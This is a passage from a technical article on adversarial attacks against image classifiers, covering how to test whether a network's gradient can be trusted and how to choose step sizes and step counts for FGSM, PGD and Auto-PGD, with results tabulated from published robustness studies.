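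The last column shows why checking only the total is not enough. Users usually add samples until the credits sum to approximately $F(x)-F(x')$. At that point, the errors for individual pixels may still be large but cancel in the sum. The same cancellation helps an attack predict the change in the output, but a sign step also depends on the individual slopes, and the total doesn't show which of them have the wrong sign.

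The sample counts also imply a rough step length. If a typical pixel has about half the full brightness, it changes by about 128 levels between the black image and the actual one. Spread over 137 to 269 samples, that is about half a level to one level per step, close to the one-level steps that Kurakin and colleagues chose for BIM. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a similar number of samples, 128, was enough for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, though it compared this with a 300-sample run, not the exact integral.

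An attack may need shorter steps than this. The path from a black image passes through darkened versions of the same picture and was not chosen to lower the output, whereas the FGSM direction tends to cross more boundaries than a random one. The averages in the table also leave out the images that needed more than 1,000 samples, where even steps of about an eighth of a brightness level would have left an error above 5%.

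## Testing whether the gradient can be trusted on a given network

Most of the evidence comes from networks that are small, untrained or trained to resist attacks, so it doesn't show how far the gradient can be trusted on a particular AlexNet, VGG or ResNet. Anyone able to attack a network can measure this directly. The simplest test needs one gradient and a few forward passes per image.

### A ladder of distances

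This check runs the network in test mode on images that it classifies correctly, and computes the gradient of the true-class logit once for each image. It then moves the image against the sign of that gradient by 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255. Every move starts from the original image and uses the original gradient. Pixel values have to stay fractional for steps shorter than one level.

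Let $\delta_h$ be the move of $h$ levels, after clipping to the valid brightness range. The number to record is the actual change divided by the predicted one:

$$r(h)=\frac{F(x+\delta_h)-F(x)}{\nabla F(x)\cdot\delta_h}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the prediction was exact, and 0.5 means the logit fell half as far as predicted. A negative ratio means the logit rose, so the step was misleading. Two useful summaries at each distance are the share of images with a negative ratio and the median relative error, $|r-1|$. If none of 1,000 images has a negative ratio, the true share is probably below 0.3%.

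At very short distances the ratio should approach 1. If it doesn't, the most likely cause is a set-up mistake, such as a network left in training mode, a layer that adds random noise, or a gradient of the wrong function. Rounding can also distort the ratio for the shortest moves, in which case 64-bit arithmetic helps, and 16-bit arithmetic is unsuitable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained their networks in half precision but always attacked them in 32-bit, because imprecise gradients can make a network look more robust than it is.

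The same ladder can be run on the true class's lead over its strongest competitor, which decides the answer. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) did something similar on MNIST, moving one image along the gradient of the loss and plotting its logits against their linear forecasts. The two agreed closely for small moves. For every test image, they also compared the predicted distance at which the answer would change with the actual distance. For example, if the lead is 3 and shrinks by 1.5 per level, the predicted distance is 2 levels. The predictions were most accurate for images that needed only a short move.

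Melamed and colleagues plotted logits in the same way for robust networks, at 100 points on the way to an adversarial example. The logits mostly stayed close to their forecasts, but they looked less linear on an image on which AutoAttack had failed. They conjecture that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack. If so, the median ratio can look good even when the gradient fails on the images that decide a robustness test, so the spread of the ratios matters too.

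### Reading a step size from the ladder

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe an imaginary network, tested on 1,000 images along the attack direction.

| Step (levels) | Average predicted fall | Average actual fall | Wrong sign | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0% | 2% |
| 1/4 | 0.10 | 0.096 | 0% | 4% |
| 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.185 | 0% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 1% | 15% |
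| 2 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 4% | 30% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.64 | 19% | 60% |
| 8 | 3.20 | −0.64 | 64% | 120% |

With a budget of 8 levels, FGSM would raise this network's logit by 0.64 on average, and its step would be misleading for 64% of the images. A step of 4 levels still lowers the average logit, but by only 0.08 more than a step of 2. A sensible upper limit for the step is 2 levels, where the logit falls by 70% of the predicted amount and 4% of the steps are misleading. An attack with 2-level steps can still reach the edge of the budget in four steps.

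*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (Philipp and Carbonell, 2018) gives a more precise rule. It accepts a distance only if the actual change is between $1/T$ and $T$ times the predicted change, there and at every shorter distance, where $T$ is a chosen tolerance. With $T=2$, the averages in the table pass at a distance of 2 levels and fail at 4. The ladder checks only seven distances, so it can miss a rise between two of them. Checking a few extra distances where the ratio changes quickly makes that less likely.

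Philipp and Carbonell also define a coefficient that estimates the usable distance without a ladder:

$$\mathrm{NLC}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E_x\operatorname{Tr}\big(D(x)\,C_x\,D(x)^{\top}\big)}{\operatorname{Tr}(C_f)}} .$$

Here $D(x)$ is the matrix of slopes of all the outputs at $x$, and $C_x$ and $C_f$ are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs over the dataset. The coefficient compares how much the outputs would vary if the local slopes held everywhere with how much they actually vary. It is 1 for a linear function. A value of 10 means the linear forecast typically holds for about a tenth of the distance over which the data vary. In untrained fully connected networks, the coefficient closely matched the median of direct measurements.

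This length is too long for an attack, because the coefficient describes random directions that resemble the variation between natural images, and an attack doesn't follow those. For example, if pixel values typically differ from their average by 60 levels, a coefficient of 3 implies a usable distance of about 20 levels, more than most attack budgets. The tolerance rule is still useful when applied to the attack direction.

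The ladder also shows roughly how much smaller steps would help. In the table, halving the step halves the relative error, as it would for a smooth function with constant curvature. If the error came from kinks with random jumps, halving the step would reduce it by a factor of only about 1.4.

A sign step that is safe at the clean image can be too long later in the attack. Repeating the ladder from images that the attack reaches halfway through checks for this.

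A ladder also can't show how the gradient behaves beyond its largest distance. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) solved 54 linear programs, each using the network's local linear formula to find the smallest change, measured by the sum of the absolute pixel changes, that should make a chosen wrong class win. None of the changes worked, and all 54 left the linear region in which the formula was exact. Leaving the region doesn't explain the failure by itself, since an ordinary attack step on AlexNet probably crosses hundreds of region boundaries. The changes were also far larger than any standard budget, and over such distances even a gradient that changes slowly may end up pointing in a completely different direction.

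### Random directions look smoother

Running the ladder along random directions, with each pixel moved up or down by $h$ levels at random, provides a comparison. The ratio $r$ is a poor measure here because the predicted change along a random direction is so small that a tiny error can make the ratio huge or negative. The absolute error, $|F(x+\delta)-F(x)-\nabla F(x)\cdot\delta|$, is a fairer measure.

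Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this error for the loss of two 18-layer ResNets on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 8/255. One network had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which trains on attacked images. In both, the error was much higher along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This fits Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that lines toward FGSM images tend to cross more boundaries.

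In the imaginary network, the average error at 8 levels is 3.84 along the attack direction. If the average error along random directions were only 0.05, someone who tested only random directions would conclude that the network was almost linear over the whole budget, even though FGSM fails on most of its images.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also set part of each perturbation to zero, so that fewer pixels moved but each of those still moved by the full 8 levels. The error depended strongly on the Euclidean length of the move, so the largest change to any pixel does not fully describe a step. Late in a PGD attack, clipping holds many pixels in place, which makes a step's Euclidean length smaller than it would be if every pixel moved by $\alpha$.

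### Comparing gradients at two points

The ladder measures the result of a changing gradient. To measure the change itself, compute the gradient $g$ at the image and $g'$ at a point nearby, and take their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(g,g')=\frac{g\cdot g'}{|g|\,|g'|}.$$

Andriushchenko and Flammarion define gradient alignment as the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the loss gradient at a point chosen uniformly at random within the budget. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the loss is linear over the whole budget, gradient alignment is exactly 1.

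They tracked it while training 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. It was about 0.85 before training began. In a network trained on FGSM images, it reached 0.95, then dropped to 0.05 within one epoch (one pass through the training images), when this one-step training collapsed. At the same time, accuracy on PGD images fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy on FGSM images jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The FGSM and PGD perturbations also stopped pointing in similar directions. Before the collapse, PGD had never raised the average loss to more than 1.05 times the loss FGSM reached, so a single gradient had been enough to attack the network almost as well as PGD did.

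A network with one convolutional layer and four filters shows how alignment can become so low. After the same kind of collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Its ReLUs were mostly off on a clean image, but a little random noise switched nearly half of them on. Suppose all the ReLUs have equal weight, and noise raises the share that are on from 1% to 50% without turning any off. The cosine is then $0.01/\sqrt{0.01\times0.5}$, or 0.14. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, the network's alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

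They turned the measure into a training penalty called GradAlign, which penalizes low alignment. *SORA* (2026) proposes another method for fast adversarial training and still describes GradAlign among its comparison methods.

The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients. If $g'$ points the same way as $g$ but is ten times shorter, the cosine is 1, although the output has almost stopped falling. The relative change that Melamed and colleagues measured does depend on length. With $\rho=|g'|/|g|$, the two measures are related by

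$$\frac{|g'-g|}{|g|}=\sqrt{1+\rho^2-2\rho\cos(g,g')}.$$

For gradients of equal length, a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a relative change of 0.32, and a cosine of 0.05 to 1.38. A relative change of 2.5 requires the gradient to grow to at least 1.5 times its original length, and the cosine does not measure changes in length.

For a sign step, a third number is more directly useful:

$$q=\frac{g'\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g)}{\|g\|_1},$$

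where $g'$ is the gradient at the end of the step. It gives the fraction of the original slope that remains there in the direction of travel, if clipping plays no part. When $q$ is 1 the slope hasn't changed, and when it is negative the output is already rising. Under constant curvature, $r=(1+q)/2$, so the 2-level step in the table, with $r=0.7$, has a $q$ of 0.4. An iterative attack computes both gradients anyway, so it can record $q$ at every step at almost no cost.

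### Searching for the largest gap

Both the ladder and the cosine examine only a few chosen points, and the forecast may be much worse elsewhere in the budget. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, search for the point where it is worst. For a loss $J$, they define the local linearity measure as

$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|J(x+\delta)-J(x)-\nabla J(x)\cdot\delta\big| ,$$

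where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. They estimated the maximum with 50 steps of PGD, aimed at the gap instead of the loss. Such a search should start from a random point, because at the clean image the gap and its gradient are both zero.

If the predicted increase in loss for a step exceeds $\gamma$, the step must raise the loss. FGSM is therefore certain to raise the loss whenever $\epsilon\|\nabla J(x)\|_1$ is greater than $\gamma$. In practice, the search may miss the worst point and finds only a lower bound on $\gamma$, so exceeding that estimate doesn't prove that the loss will rise. The search also relies on gradients, so it can fail on the networks where the test matters most. However, the definition of $\gamma$ is stricter than an attacker needs, because the worst point may be far from any path an attack would take, and a loss that rises more than predicted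 also counts as an error.

Qin and colleagues applied the measure to wide 28-layer ResNets, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The number of PGD steps used to make the training images had a large effect:

| PGD steps in training | Size of $\gamma$ | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | About 10 | 84% | 0% |
| 4, 8 or 16 | About 0.1 | 87–88% | 46% |

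A gap of 10 is very large for a ten-class problem, where a network that gave every class the same probability would have a loss of 2.3.

They also trained networks with a penalty on $\gamma$ and found that this brought the results of weak attacks closer to those of strong ones. On CIFAR-10, a penalized network's accuracy was 53.32% under the weakest attack they compared and 51.14% under the strongest, a drop of 2.18 percentage points. The drop was 5.64 points for a network with ordinary adversarial training. We would expect this if extra steps and restarts improve an attack less when the gradient is steadier.

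*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) uses a version that needs less computation, measuring the gap only at the FGSM image. This amounts to testing only the last distance in a ladder, using the loss. Li and Yu found that this error jumped when one-step training collapsed but stayed negligible under a multi-step training method.

### Logits and cross-entropy can disagree

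A logit and a cross-entropy loss can give very different results on the same image, even if the logits are exactly linear. With two classes, if the true class's logit exceeds the other by $m$, the loss is $J=\log(1+e^{-m})$. Its slope with respect to $m$ is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class.

Suppose the lead is 10 and a step reduces it by exactly the predicted 12, to −2. At the start $1-p$ is only 0.000045, so the predicted rise in the loss is 0.0005. The actual rise is 2.13, about 3,900 times as large. The softmax was saturated, meaning that the probability was so close to 1 that small changes in the logits hardly affected it. A ladder run on the loss would therefore show a huge relative error, even though the change in the lead was predicted exactly.

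This error favours the attack. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so if the logits are linear along a step, the loss rises at least as much as its gradient predicts. The softmax alone therefore can't mislead an attack that steps to raise the loss, though it can inflate $\gamma$. With two classes, the loss curves most where $p$ is one half, and a successful attack crosses that point when the predicted class changes.

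Saturation can also hide errors. While $p$ stays close to 1, the loss barely changes, so its absolute error looks small even if the logits are far from their forecasts. Checking the attack's own loss shows how that attack will behave. Checking the logits or the lead as well shows whether the error comes from the network or the softmax. Qin and colleagues used differences between logits in their strongest attacks because this reduced accuracy more than using cross-entropy.

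### A reliable gradient in a weak network

These tests check whether the gradient can be trusted, not whether the network is robust. A linear classifier passes all of them perfectly when they are run on its logits, yet FGSM fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression model almost every time.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, compared such measurements with robustness on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. The networks shared one design with two convolutional layers. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 of the brightness range. Durgule ran 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 correctly classified images per network and measured the cosine between successive gradients. The attacks used a budget of 0.1 for the cosines in this table:

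| Training budget | Accuracy under attack, budget 0.1 | Accuracy under attack, budget 0.2 | Cosine at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.0% | 8.4% | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 75.3% | 68.2% | 0.20 |

The abstract describes the alignment patterns of these two networks as similar, but their cosines at the first step are far apart, and the network with the less steady gradient is more robust. Their average losses ended up close, at 0.39 and 0.44. This is less surprising than Durgule suggests, because the attacks that produced those losses used a budget of 0.1, and the two networks are about equally robust at that budget. Their robustness differs greatly only at 0.2.

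The study covers one small architecture and one easy dataset, and its steps of about 6 brightness levels are long for colour photographs. It still shows that high alignment isn't necessary for robustness. Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, similarly concluded from another simple network that keeping the loss nearly linear may be enough to prevent the collapse of one-step training but isn't necessary.

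If the gradient passes these tests and the attack still fails, the network may be robust, or the attack may be faulty. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) provides checks that separate problems in the loss from problems in the attack. One check flags any run that finds an image that fools the network but ends on one the network classifies correctly. The PGD implementations in four widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, returned the last image even in such runs, so they counted successful attacks as failures.

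## Choosing the step size and the number of steps

Testing a series of distances gives an upper limit for the step size on one network, but an attack also needs enough steps. An attack with too few steps leaves part of its perturbation budget unused, and one whose steps are too long overshoots. Results from attacks on real networks show how much each error weakens the attack.

### One long step on ordinary ResNets

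Tao and colleagues attacked three ordinary ResNets for comparison with their adaptive ones. The table shows the percentage of images each network still classified correctly after FGSM. Attack budgets are in brightness levels.

| Budget | ResNet-101, ImageNet | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.31 | 93.68 | 92.63 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 36.00 | 31.33 |
| 2 | 8.39 | 25.77 | 21.45 |
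| 4 | 10.14 | 20.61 | 16.76 |
| 8 | 12.89 | 16.03 | 12.01 |
| 16 | 9.67 | – | – |

(Tao and colleagues label the ImageNet figures "mIoU", a score for networks that label every pixel. An ImageNet picture has a single label, so the figures must be ordinary accuracies.)

A budget of 8 levels allows every change that a budget of 2 allows, so accuracy under a perfect attack could never rise with the budget. Under FGSM, however, the accuracy of ResNet-101 rises from 8.39% at 2 levels to 12.89% at 8. FGSM computes its direction once, at the clean image, so the images it produces from that image at different budgets lie on one straight line, except where pixels reach black or white. The ImageNet column therefore reflects the network's answers, rather than its logits, at increasing distances along these lines. At least 4.5% of the images were misclassified at 2 levels but classified correctly at 8.

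The true class regained its lead somewhere between those two distances, so a shorter step in the same direction would have succeeded. The whole step isn't necessarily misleading in the strict sense, because the lead at 8 levels may still be smaller than it was on the clean image. Accuracy falls again at 16 levels, perhaps because a change that large damages the picture whatever its direction.

The values in the CIFAR-10 columns never rise, but FGSM still leaves 12 to 16% of the images correctly classified at a budget of 8. With the same budget, 100 steps of BIM fooled both networks on every image, even when the attack had to produce a particular wrong class.

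This comparison can't show that BIM did better because its steps were shorter, because BIM also computed 100 gradients where FGSM computed one. The paper's main text doesn't give BIM's step size. An attack with 100 steps of 8 levels might have done well too.

In their other comparison, Tao and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 100. They let the attacks change only 5% of the pixels, because iterative attacks succeed on every image when they can change every pixel. On ResNet-110, BIM succeeded on 49.54% of images, PGD on 48.80% and AutoAttack on 50.84%. On ResNet-32, the figures were 56.83%, 55.39% and 58.30%. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks adjust their own step size, but AutoAttack also uses other losses and methods, so a better step size can explain at most part of its lead of about 1.4 points over BIM.

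### Sweeps with a fixed budget

BIM, by Kurakin and colleagues, and PGD, by Mądry and colleagues, replaced the single step with many, but both keep the step size fixed during the attack. Later researchers found better settings. Mądry and colleagues had released a robust CIFAR-10 network as a challenge to attackers, and *WITCHcraft* (2019) reports that tuning the step size of a 40-step PGD attack was enough to improve on their result. The paper's own attack draws its step sizes at random and did best with an average step of 3 levels.

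*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared PGD step sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, including ordinarily trained ones. It ran 150 steps with step sizes of $\epsilon$, $\epsilon/2$, $\epsilon/4$, $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/25$ and $\epsilon/75$. Even the smallest step size adds up to $2\epsilon$ over 150 steps, so every setting could reach every allowed image, and the differences between settings come from the step size alone. For a limit on each pixel, $\epsilon/10$ worked best on average, which is 0.8 levels for a budget of 8. For a limit on Euclidean distance, $\epsilon/4$ worked best.

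The most detailed figures come from Croce and Hein (2020), *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They attacked dozens of published defences with three fixed step sizes, using 100 steps and five restarts. The defended networks differ from ordinary ones, though several share the ResNet design. The table gives accuracy under attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

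| Network | $\epsilon/10$ | $\epsilon/4$ | $2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 46.10 | 45.93 | 47.45 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 52.06 | 51.90 | 53.30 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, ImageNet | 31.5 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Wide ResNet, "free" adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.45 | 45.60 | 48.83 |
| ResNet-110, restricted hidden space, CIFAR-10 | 17.04 | 13.79 | 4.39 |

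On the first three networks, making the step 2.5 times as long changes the result by less than 0.2 points, so any step size in this range works about equally well. A step of $2\epsilon$ does 1.4 to 2.6 points worse than the better of the other two. The step size matters more on the wide ResNet, where the shortest step is clearly the best.

In the last row, the attack with the longest step is by far the strongest, which contradicts the advice to take smaller steps. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences make the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient methods, and that an attack with huge steps succeeds because it acts as a partly informed random search. Adversarial images exist near the clean ones, but the gradient rarely leads to them, a condition called gradient masking.

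### Enough travel to reach the edge

The gradient predicts the largest change when every pixel is at the edge of its budget, so an attack should at least be able to get there. From the clean image, $K$ steps of size $\alpha$ can do this only if

$$K\alpha\ge\epsilon .$$

A random start can put a pixel at one edge of its allowed range when the gradient points toward the other edge. $K$ steps of size $\alpha$ can cross the whole range only if $K\alpha\ge2\epsilon$.

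Both conditions assume that a pixel always moves the same way. If its slope has the wrong sign for $r$ of the steps, the attack loses those steps and needs as many again to undo them. A pixel that starts a distance $D$ from the edge then needs

$$K\ge\frac{D}{\alpha}+2r .$$

For a budget of 8 levels, Kurakin and colleagues' rule gives 10 steps of one level each, so a pixel can take only one step in the wrong direction and still change by the full 8 levels.

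The steps can differ in size. *PGD-Imp* (2024), which aims for changes that people can't see, gives each step a weight and scales the weights so that the steps add up to the budget. With a budget of 8 levels and weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the steps would be 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 levels. When the attack starts from the clean image, these steps are just enough to move a pixel to the edge of the allowed range, so a single step in the wrong direction keeps it from getting there.

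A random start may make an attack less successful when its steps add up to no more than the budget. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025), all attacks on an ordinary ResNet-34 used a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of a tenth of the budget, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. BIM, which starts from the clean image, fooled the network on 99.6% of them, and PGD, which starts from a random point nearby, on 98.7%.

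Ten such steps add up to $\epsilon$, but a pixel with a random start can need to move as far as $2\epsilon$ to reach the edge of its range. If each pixel starts at a uniformly random point in its range and always moves in the same direction, half the pixels start on the side they are moving toward and reach the edge. The others stop, on average, halfway between the original value and the edge. The average distance from the original value is therefore three quarters of $\epsilon$, whereas under BIM it would be the full $\epsilon$. This could explain the difference of nine images in 1,000, though Tao, Long and colleagues did not test it.

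### Too little travel in a tabular experiment

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found a much larger effect in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, a study of classifiers for computer security. In earlier work, they had found that PGD was weaker than FGSM, even though PGD repeats the same kind of step with fresh gradients. They varied the step size to find out why.

One of their networks sorts records of internet traffic into normal and malicious. It has two hidden layers and takes 43 numbers, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their Robustness Index is the average accuracy under attack over budgets from 0 to 0.30, so a higher index means a weaker attack. FGSM gave an index of 0.713. PGD always took ten steps:

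| Step size | Total travel in ten steps | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

The network's accuracy without any attack was about 0.774, so PGD with the smallest step hardly did anything.

Clipping moves a value that overshoots the budget back to the edge and no further. At a budget of 0.033, four steps of 0.01 in the same direction therefore put the value exactly where FGSM would. Rajhans and Khawarev argue instead that ten such steps overshoot the edge and that clipping then pulls the input back, so the attack never reaches the boundary that FGSM jumps to directly. At a budget of 0.30, they count ten steps of 0.01 as the whole budget, but the steps add up to only 0.10.

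The reach condition explains the results better. With a step of 0.01, the attack can move at most 0.10 even when the budget is larger, while FGSM always uses the whole budget. The three step sizes too small to cover a budget of 0.30 did worse than FGSM, and the two that can cover it did better. The index also changes by almost 0.1 between steps of 0.005 and 0.05, where total travel limits the attack, and by only 0.005 after that.

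This explanation predicts that accuracy under PGD with a step of 0.01 will stop falling once the budget exceeds 0.10. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend setting the step to the budget divided by the number of steps. This corrects the main fault, but the attack can then use the full budget only if no step goes in the wrong direction. The effect would also occur with photographs, although they describe it as specific to rescaled tabular data. Ten steps of a quarter of a level can use only 2.5 levels of a budget of 8.

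### Steps that jump from edge to edge

At the other extreme, a step of $2\epsilon$ or more sends any pixel with a nonzero slope to one edge of its range, wherever it was before. If no slope is exactly zero, the attack then visits only the corners of the allowed box. If a pixel's slope changes sign between the two edges, the pixel can jump back and forth for as long as the attack runs.

Shorter steps let each pixel take more values within the budget. From a clean start with a budget of 8, a pixel that moves in steps of 2 levels can take nine values, from −8 to 8 in twos. Steps of 0.8 levels allow 21 values. If the step doesn't divide the budget evenly, clipping the pixel at an edge shifts the values it takes afterwards. With steps of 3, a pixel goes from 0 to 3, 6 and 8, then back to 5 and 2. Random step sizes also let a pixel take more values, which may be one reason why *WITCHcraft* found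 them most helpful when the steps were large.

An attack that visits only corners can still find the highest loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, its highest value within the budget would be at a corner, and one long step would find it. For a convex loss the highest value is also at a corner, but the gradient at the clean image may lead to the wrong one. An attack with long steps then compares a few corners, while one with shorter steps can adjust as the gradient changes along the way.

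Long steps can also help when the gradient is small or irregular. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* includes a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 with an unusual loss but without adversarial training. Steps of $\epsilon/10$ and $\epsilon/2$ both left its accuracy at 90.2%, because the softmax was so saturated that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounded to zero, which no step size could fix. Dividing all the logits by a million restored the gradient without changing any of the network's answers. Accuracy then fell to 12.9% with steps of $\epsilon/10$ and to 2.5% with steps of $\epsilon/2$.

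### Why a fixed sign step need not converge

An attack that can move far enough may still never converge to the best image. Tao, Long and colleagues explain this by rewriting the sign function. Since $\operatorname{sign}(g_i)=g_i/|g_i|$, a sign step is an ordinary gradient step in which pixel $i$ has its own step size, $\alpha/|g_i|$. This step size grows without limit as $g_i$ approaches zero, where ordinary gradient descent would slow down. They cite simple convex problems on which sign steps fail to converge.

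Reducing $\alpha$ over time stops a pixel from alternating across a kink, but it doesn't help in the earlier ravine, $F(u,v)=10|u-v|-(u+v)$, where sign steps of any size almost never move the attack along the floor. The gradients on the two sides of the ravine are $(9,-11)$ and $(-11,9)$. Their sum is $(-2,-2)$, and a step against it raises both pixels, which moves the attack along the floor. Attacks with momentum add earlier gradients to the current one before taking the sign, so they can find this direction if the earlier gradients have enough weight.

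AdaGrad, a method for training neural networks, keeps the sizes of the slopes instead. It divides each pixel's slope by the root mean square of that pixel's slopes so far. In the ravine this divisor settles near 10 for both pixels, so the moves are about 0.9 and 1.1 times the current step size. The small difference between them moves the attack along the ravine.

Tao, Long and colleagues prove that their attack, which combines momentum with such a divisor, converges if the loss is a concave function of the image. They consider this assumption mild because the budget is small. But where the logits are nearly linear, the cross-entropy is convex, not concave. The highest loss is then at a corner of the box, and clipping can keep a sign attack there. Failure to converge therefore matters most when the best value of a pixel lies strictly inside its range.

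In practice, the attacks did almost equally well on the ResNet-34. AdaGrad fooled it on 99.8% of the pictures, BIM on 99.6%, and an attack with momentum and sign steps on 100%. The new attacks were mainly meant to fool other networks with the same altered pictures, and the differences there were larger.

### How Auto-PGD changes its step

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD, the APGD that MALT uses, starts with very long steps and shortens them when they stop working. The user chooses only the loss and the number of steps. For a loss $J$, a step of size $\eta$ from image $x_k$ has two parts:

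$$z=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_k+\eta\operatorname{sign}(\nabla J(x_k))\big\},$$

$$x_{k+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_k+0.75\,(z-x_k)+0.25\,(x_k-x_{k-1})\big\}.$$

The point $z$ is where ordinary PGD would go. Auto-PGD moves three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move. Suppose the budget is 8 levels and a pixel has just moved from its original value to +8 when its slope changes sign. With a step size of $\eta=16$, PGD would send it to −8. Auto-PGD moves it by −12 and adds 2, so it lands at −2.

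The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Set $\eta$ to $2\epsilon$ and take an ordinary PGD step.
2. Continue with the two-part step above, and keep a copy of the image with the highest loss so far.
3. At certain checkpoints, halve $\eta$ if either of two conditions holds. One is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. The other is that $\eta$ stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not improved since then.
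4. After halving $\eta$, go back to the best image and continue from there.
5. At the end, return the best image.

For an attack with 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The first interval is the longest because the attack is meant to explore the whole box before it searches any part closely. The attack keeps its initial step size at the first checkpoint only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. With a budget of 8 levels, the step size $\eta$ starts at 16 levels. If the attack halves it at every checkpoint, it falls to 1 level after step 70 and an eighth of a level after step 93.

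The 75% condition in effect tests the gradient throughout the attack. Momentum aside, if a step fails to raise the loss, the gradient was misleading on that step. Auto-PGD therefore allows up to a quarter of its steps to be misleading and shortens them when the share is higher. It needs no separate ladder of step sizes, and it repeats the test near the images the attack has reached.

The other condition detects attacks that go in circles. An attack could raise the loss slightly in three steps and undo the entire increase in the fourth, which would satisfy the 75% rule indefinitely without any progress.

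### What the automatic step gains

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended networks, using each of the three fixed step sizes for PGD with and without momentum. Of these six versions, the one that most often did best used momentum and steps of $\epsilon/4$. The table gives the networks' average accuracy under each attack, for three losses. Two of the losses use gaps between logits, and one of these divides the gap by another gap so that rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss.

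| Loss | Best fixed version | Auto-PGD | Networks where Auto-PGD beat all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Gap between logits | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| Rescaled gap | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The automatic step lowers the average by between 0.8 and 1.9 points. Fixed steps beat it mainly on networks where steps of $2\epsilon$ did best. Changing the loss matters more. With Auto-PGD, the average is 5.5 points lower with the rescaled gap than with cross-entropy, so when time is limited, it makes sense to check the loss before refining the step size.

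In a separate test with up to 1,000 steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10, fixed-step attacks soon stopped improving, whatever their step size. Attacks with extremely short steps took longer to level off but didn't reach a higher loss. When Auto-PGD had more steps, it explored for longer, so its loss rose more slowly but ended higher. A large number of steps is therefore weak evidence of a strong attack if the step size never changes.

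Auto-PGD also forms the core of AutoAttack, which adds an attack that looks for the nearest misclassified input and one that needs no gradients. On 49 defended networks, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The step size doesn't explain all of the difference, because AutoAttack also changes the loss and the attack method. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. A single run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone produced most of that drop, lowering accuracy to 44.75%.

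### Current practice

Fixed steps have remained common alongside AutoAttack. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) describes two common step sizes for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. One is $\epsilon/4$, used in several papers behind the public ranking RobustBench. The other is $2\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps, for example $2\epsilon/40$, which lets the attack move just far enough to reach any allowed pixel value from any random start. With this second step size, an ordinarily trained network's accuracy under attack was 0.03% at a budget of 8/255.

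Recent papers use different settings. Tao, Long and colleagues used ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ in 2025, while Durgule used 20 steps of roughly $\epsilon/4$ in 2026. Rajhans and Khawarev used a default step of 0.01 at every budget.

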